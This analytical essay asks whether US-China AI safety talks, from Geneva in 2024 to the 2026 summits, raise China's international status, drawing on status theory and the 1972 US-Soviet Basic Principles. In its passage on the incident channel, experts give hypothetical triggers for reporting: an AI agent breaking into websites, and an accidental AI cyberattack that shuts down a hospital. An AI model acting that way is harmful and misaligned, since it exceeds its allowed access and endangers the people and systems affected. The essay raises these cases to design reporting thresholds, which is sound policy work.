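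But the same brief highlighted a finding by the American company Anthropic that people linked to or aligned with Chinese state bodies had misused its model Claude against dissidents and Uyghurs. The operations reportedly monitored more than 100 WhatsApp groups to find people with weaknesses to exploit, such as relatives still in Xinjiang. AI misuse is already a danger to these exiles, and the suspected culprit is the government that Washington would be talking to.

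When organizers state that a meeting is limited to accidents and terrorism, most onlookers understand that nobody has approved of Chinese surveillance. But an exile may take the same statement to mean that the participants have agreed to ignore what is happening to her. Global Voices made a similar complaint about the Urumqi forum, where officials promoted digital technology in a region known for mass surveillance without publicly mentioning that history.

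Rights groups' objections to the Bletchley summit were mostly about technology companies and Britain rather than China's presence. NTD reported that some campaigners opposed China's invitation. But more than 100 organizations, experts and campaigners signed the letter described in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, whose main complaints were that large technology companies dominated the event and that it had sidelined the people most affected by AI. ARTICLE 19 used the occasion to demand that Britain halt its own mass surveillance.

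Official favors to Beijing can make exiles more afraid even if nobody comes to respect the Chinese government more. After Britain approved a very large Chinese embassy, Kerry Moscogiuri of Amnesty International UK said the decision sent "a deeply troubling signal to diaspora communities" and increased their fear of harassment and surveillance. A workshop on model testing should cause much less alarm because, unlike an embassy, it doesn't give Chinese officials a permanent base near the people who fear them. A government could reduce the alarm further by meeting exile groups before official talks and telling them whether it will bring up the use of AI against them.

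## Whether a peer great power gains status

China already has embassies in almost every capital, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and AI laboratories that trail only the best American ones. Its president, Xi Jinping, met Donald Trump three times between May and November 2026. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, had much more status to gain when he met Trump in Singapore. Defenders of AI talks can therefore argue that China gains no status from them, since other states acknowledged its rank long ago.

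Critics can reply that status is specific to a field. Norway counts for more as a mediator than as a military power, and a state can be a great power for decades without being one of the countries that others expect to settle questions about AI. In 2023, China was one of 28 countries at the Bletchley Park summit. Three years later, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Going from one of 28 countries to one of two looks like a gain in status. But Chinese models also improved greatly in those years, and that improvement may have raised China's status without any meeting.

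Both arguments can be right because scholars use "status" for both membership in a club and a place in a ranking, as MacDonald and Parent complained. China has belonged to the club of great powers for decades, but it could still climb in a ranking of AI powers or join a club with only two members.

### Counting embassies

The political scientist Marina Duque measures status from what governments do. According to BISA's *Author Meets Critics* (2026), she argues in *The Making of International Status* that a state's rank depends more on its relations with other states than on its army or wealth. She traces the present hierarchy to the nineteenth century, when European empires divided the world into "civilized" peoples entitled to sovereignty and others who supposedly could not govern themselves.

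Duque calls status a form of recognition, meaning that other states acknowledge a state's importance, not that they recognize it legally. She measures status through the network of embassies. An embassy costs money and staff, so a government that can't afford one everywhere has to decide which capitals matter, and everyone can see its choice.

Her central finding is that states with high standing attract more acknowledgment, which raises their standing further. For example, a small country choosing where to open its next embassy will favor a capital where its ambassador can meet many other ambassadors, and the new embassy makes that capital a little more attractive to the next country.

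States find it hard to raise their status deliberately. In a review of the book, Krakowski reports that governments have built nuclear weapons or adopted human rights conventions inspired by the West, but that these demanding efforts have rarely raised their status. Closeness to Western states and their values mattered more. If AI safety pledges resemble those conventions, China would gain little status by signing them. A dialogue with Washington could help more, because it is a relationship with the most important Western state.

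However, a state near the top has little room to rise. Here is a simple model, which is not Duque's. Let *s* be the share of all possible acknowledgment that a state already has. Suppose that its yearly gain is proportional both to *s*, because acknowledgment attracts more, and to 1 − *s*, because only the holdouts can still be won over:

yearly gain = *k* × *s* × (1 − *s*).

If *k* is 0.2, a state with half of the possible acknowledgment gains 5 percentage points in a year, while a state with 95% gains about 1 point. A state with 5% also gains about 1 point, because it has little standing to build on. On these assumptions, middling AI powers, not China, have the most to gain from a seat at AI safety talks.

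Duque's measure can't show whether China gains status in AI, because no country will open an embassy in Beijing over two presidents' discussion of model testing. Researchers would need a measure more specific to AI, such as which governments other states consult first after an AI accident or whom they ask to draft technical standards.

A public meeting might also matter when everyone already agrees about a state's rank. Dafoe and colleagues pointed out that status depends on what each state expects the others to acknowledge. Officials in Brasília and Jakarta may each have decided privately that China is the second AI power. When an American president says so on television, each learns that the others have heard it too, and treating China that way becomes less risky. This is probably the strongest argument that a summit adds to a state's status, though it applies only where officials were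 still unsure of one another's views.

### What a rising power may want

In *Quest for Status*, their 2019 book on China and Russia, Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko study status from the point of view of the state that wants more of it. They begin with a theory from social psychology that people want their own group to compare well with others, and that a group that ranks below another can respond in three ways. It can adopt the higher group's standards to join it (social mobility), try to beat the higher group at what it does best (social competition), or find another measure on which it comes out ahead (social creativity).

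China has arguably done all three in AI. Its companies signed the same safety commitments as foreign companies in Seoul, its laboratories are trying to match American models, and its government founded an AI organization that focuses on developing countries. The theory implies that a rising power's choice depends partly on whether the higher-status group seems willing to admit it. If membership looks impossible, competing or forming a rival group makes more sense.

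Larson and Shevchenko expect a state near the top to keep caring about status. Only one state ranks above it, and a slight from that state may hurt more than indifference from many others. They also argue that the United States can win cooperation from China and Russia by acknowledging their standing. If so, Washington could trade status for commitments on AI safety, and critics would do better to ask what it got in return than to demand that it grant none.

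This is consistent with Duque's work, because she studies how other states behave, whereas Larson and Shevchenko study what leaders want. Beijing could value its place in a two-power dialogue highly even if no third country treated China differently.

The theory's weakness is that it can explain actions a country might take for other reasons. Building better AI models brings a country money and weapons as well as prestige, so the effort doesn't show that it wanted prestige. A better test would be a case in which a great power was called an equal and gained little else.

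### The Basic Principles of 1972

By 1972 the Soviet Union, like China today, had little general status left to gain. Washington had recognized the Soviet government in 1933. The country had held a permanent seat on the UN Security Council for a quarter of a century, and its nuclear arsenal roughly matched the American one.

On 29 May 1972, Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations in Moscow, three days after signing two agreements limiting nuclear weapons. The twelve short principles set no numerical limits. The two governments based their relations on "sovereignty, equality, non-interference in internal affairs and mutual advantage", and said that in the nuclear age there was no alternative to "peaceful coexistence", a favorite Soviet phrase. They agreed that neither should seek "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other". They also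 accepted a "special responsibility", shared with the other permanent members of the Security Council, for preventing dangerous conflicts.

Soviet leaders had wanted such a statement. The year before, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko had told a Communist Party congress that nobody could now settle any important question without the Soviet Union or against its will. An American president's signature seemed to confirm this. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the text for Nixon, recalled in his memoirs that equality meant a great deal to Brezhnev. So a power with high standing can still want its main rival to acknowledge it as an equal.

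Kissinger added that he could not imagine Chinese leaders asking for equality, because in their tradition equality was a concession they made to foreigners. If he was right, Brezhnev is a poor guide to Chinese leaders' attitudes. But Kissinger was generalizing from the few Chinese leaders he had met in the early 1970s, and Xi's government often talks about mutual respect.

The principles brought Moscow few traceable benefits. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, Brezhnev proposed that Soviet and American troops enforce the ceasefire together, and hinted that he might send his own if Washington refused. The Nixon administration put American forces on alert. Kissinger then arranged the withdrawal of the warring armies mostly without the Soviets. A little over a year later, Congress made normal trade terms depend on freer emigration, and Moscow abandoned its trade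 agreement with Washington.

The text gave Moscow the equality it had wanted, but it also set a standard of conduct that the Americans could use against the Soviets. When the Soviet Union backed Cuban troops in Angola in 1975, American officials complained that it was breaking the rule against unilateral advantage.

The Soviet Union benefited from better relations in those years, for example by buying American grain, but it could have done so without a declaration of equality. With thousands of warheads, it would also have had influence in 1975 regardless of what Nixon had signed. The case supports Larson and Shevchenko on how much a near-equal can value symbols, but gives no reason to think that the symbols changed how others treated the Soviet Union.

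### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The official US-China dialogue on AI began in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The talks made no meaningful progress. The meeting itself would have satisfied Beijing if it had mainly wanted to be seen as one of two AI powers, but its delegation seems to have wanted chips more.

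The two governments held no second round of AI talks after Geneva while Joe Biden was president, although he and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations led by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. That description leaves out the Geneva talks, which diplomats had run.

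Xi was in Washington on a state visit later that week, and both governments announced an AI agreement as the visit ended. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) quotes the parts about AI. Xinhua published the Chinese account, *Urgent* (2026), the next day. The table compares the two governments' accounts and adds what each side reported on the term itself.

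| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | No title, only "a dialogue on artificial intelligence" |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Emergencies | A channel between the two governments for SI incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
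| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The two accounts differ mainly in vocabulary. Trump had been urging people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and he wrote on social media that Xi seemed to like the term. Mint reports that the Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. The ministry said it attached importance to the American position and continued to use the term "artificial intelligence".

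A government that badly wanted Washington's approval could have adopted the new term with almost no downside. China's refusal is slight evidence that it wanted to be seen as an equal that chooses its own words, although its officials may simply have thought the term inaccurate. Each account names its own country first, which is normal practice, and neither includes a clause on equality like the one Nixon signed.

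The language of rank is easier to find in officials' statements about the relationship as a whole. On 10 November Bessent spoke at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes the prepared text that the Treasury released. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct line for reporting serious incidents.

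The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes another passage, in which Bessent said the dialogue could show how two nations reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". That phrase resembles the "special responsibility" of 1972 and places China beside the United States, but Bessent went on to say that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. At the same dinner, the committee's executive vice chair, Evan Greenberg, called the two countries "the world's two leading powers". Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) quoted his phrase.

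Hostile warnings can raise a country's status as much as talks can. Two months earlier, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Anyone who believed him would conclude that China was the only country that could beat the United States. A politician who wants to avoid raising China's status in AI would have to give up such warnings as well as the talks.

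Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the leaders agreed to involve humans in any military decision made by AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions, so it is hard to know how much Xi meant to promise. Trump announced the joint guardrails the next day but gave no details.

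As of 21 November, the two presidents had discussed AI in three cities, but the officials who were supposed to work out the details had not yet held their second meeting, which had been promised for November. Experts had expected it during or close to the Shenzhen summit. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November and were preparing the agenda and the list of participants.

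### Status, verification and chips

Critics of the 2026 talks have mostly focused on issues other than status. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published a week before one of the Trump-Xi summits, welcomes conversation but warns against signing anything. Its first example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built ships without regard to the limits, after the other navies had spent years planning around them. Its second example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then violated by secretly building an enormous weapons program.

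R Street fears that an AI treaty would fail in the same ways, because inspectors can count battleships but can't easily tell a compliant AI laboratory from one that is cheating. It also objects to the Treasury leading the talks, because it thinks finance officials should not set technical norms. These objections don't depend on any view of China. The institute itself calls the United States and China "the two leading nations locked in technological competition" over AI, a rank that a critic worried about status would want to deny China.

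The other main concern is that Washington might ease export controls on chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer supports narrow talks about extreme risks but wants Washington to reject any such deal. Including the AI dialogue in trade negotiations makes such a deal easier to propose, since the same officials handle both subjects.

So far, taking part in talks has not brought China better chips. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. After the summit, Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips. Similarly, in 1973 formal equality did not get Moscow a share in Middle East diplomacy.

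Two papers can't represent every critic, and Wong's complaint about China's campaign to shape AI rules comes closer to an argument from status. Still, the omission of a status argument makes sense, because a critic who objects that a technical dialogue raises China's status would have to explain what status it could add after three presidential summits.

China doesn't always want to be treated as a peer, either. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on reducing nuclear risks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) called three-way nuclear negotiations "neither fair nor realistic" at this stage, because China has far fewer warheads than the other two. If China were counted among the nuclear superpowers, it would face pressure to accept limits. The same could happen in AI. If Washington treats China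 as one of two AI powers, China will find it harder to claim the exemptions of a developing country.

### What unofficial dialogues add after a summit

When the American and Chinese presidents are already meeting, a dialogue between scientists can hardly raise China's status. Someone who has watched Trump praise Xi on television learns nothing more about American attitudes from a workshop in Shanghai. For the same reason, canceling the workshop would not lower China's status.

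Unofficial meetings can still help with work that summits leave undone, such as settling how the incident channel would be used. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. VOA asked several specialists about this. Paul Triolo said both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other country. He suggested one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks.

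These thresholds differ, since an agent that broke into a website without harming anyone would meet Triolo's but not Chan's. Scientists from both countries could describe twenty hypothetical incidents, have each side mark the ones it would report, and give both governments a list of the disagreements. Officials would find this awkward to do themselves because their answers might sound like promises.

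Unofficial dialogues also continue when governments stop talking. Between the Geneva meeting in May 2024 and the talks of September 2026, the International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Venice, Shanghai and London. In a dispute over chips or Taiwan, Washington and Beijing may stop using the incident channel, but scientists who know one another could still exchange warnings.

Some unofficial contact is less technical. On 12 November, a week before the Shenzhen summit, representatives of American political parties and business attended a China-US Political Dialogue in Beijing, according to UA.News' *China and US hold political dialogue ahead of APEC summit* (2026). Liu Haixing, who heads the Communist Party's international department, spoke there about mutual respect. A meeting like this gives the Party more useful publicity than a workshop on incident thresholds does, but it solves fewer problems.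 Organizers of AI safety dialogues have good reason to keep them separate from such meetings.

### Whether the United States gains too

Washington could also gain legitimacy and status, which critics seldom mention. Xi's welcome flattered Trump at least as much as any American ceremony had flattered Xi. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent to meet Trump at the airport in Shenzhen and called Trump's work on the relationship "one for the history books". Their lunch ran on while Putin waited to join them.

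Xi had a practical reason to be generous. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the newspaper that China badly needed to stop new American export controls and that Trump was its best option. On this reading, Beijing offered status in the hope of getting chips. Larson and Shevchenko recommend roughly the same trade to Washington, with the roles reversed.

The United States also gained from the ranking. Trump said after the summit that America was first in "super intelligence" and China second, and Global Times, a Chinese state-run paper, printed this without objection. But it did so in its English edition, which doesn't mean that Chinese leaders accept second place at home. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in the paper, thought Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead, which would make China an acknowledged partner and the United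 States an acknowledged leader.

Steven Ward argues that one state's gain in status usually comes at another's expense. That still holds here, but the state that loses needn't be the United States or China. Washington loses rank only if others come to see China as its equal or better. Countries that hoped for a say in AI rules lose status more directly when the two governments settle matters between themselves. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed global rules for AI at the Shenzhen summit. His opposition leaves those countries fewer places to be heard. Britain may have lost the most, because it won credit in 2023 as an intermediary between Washington and Beijing, and by 2026 the two had a direct channel.
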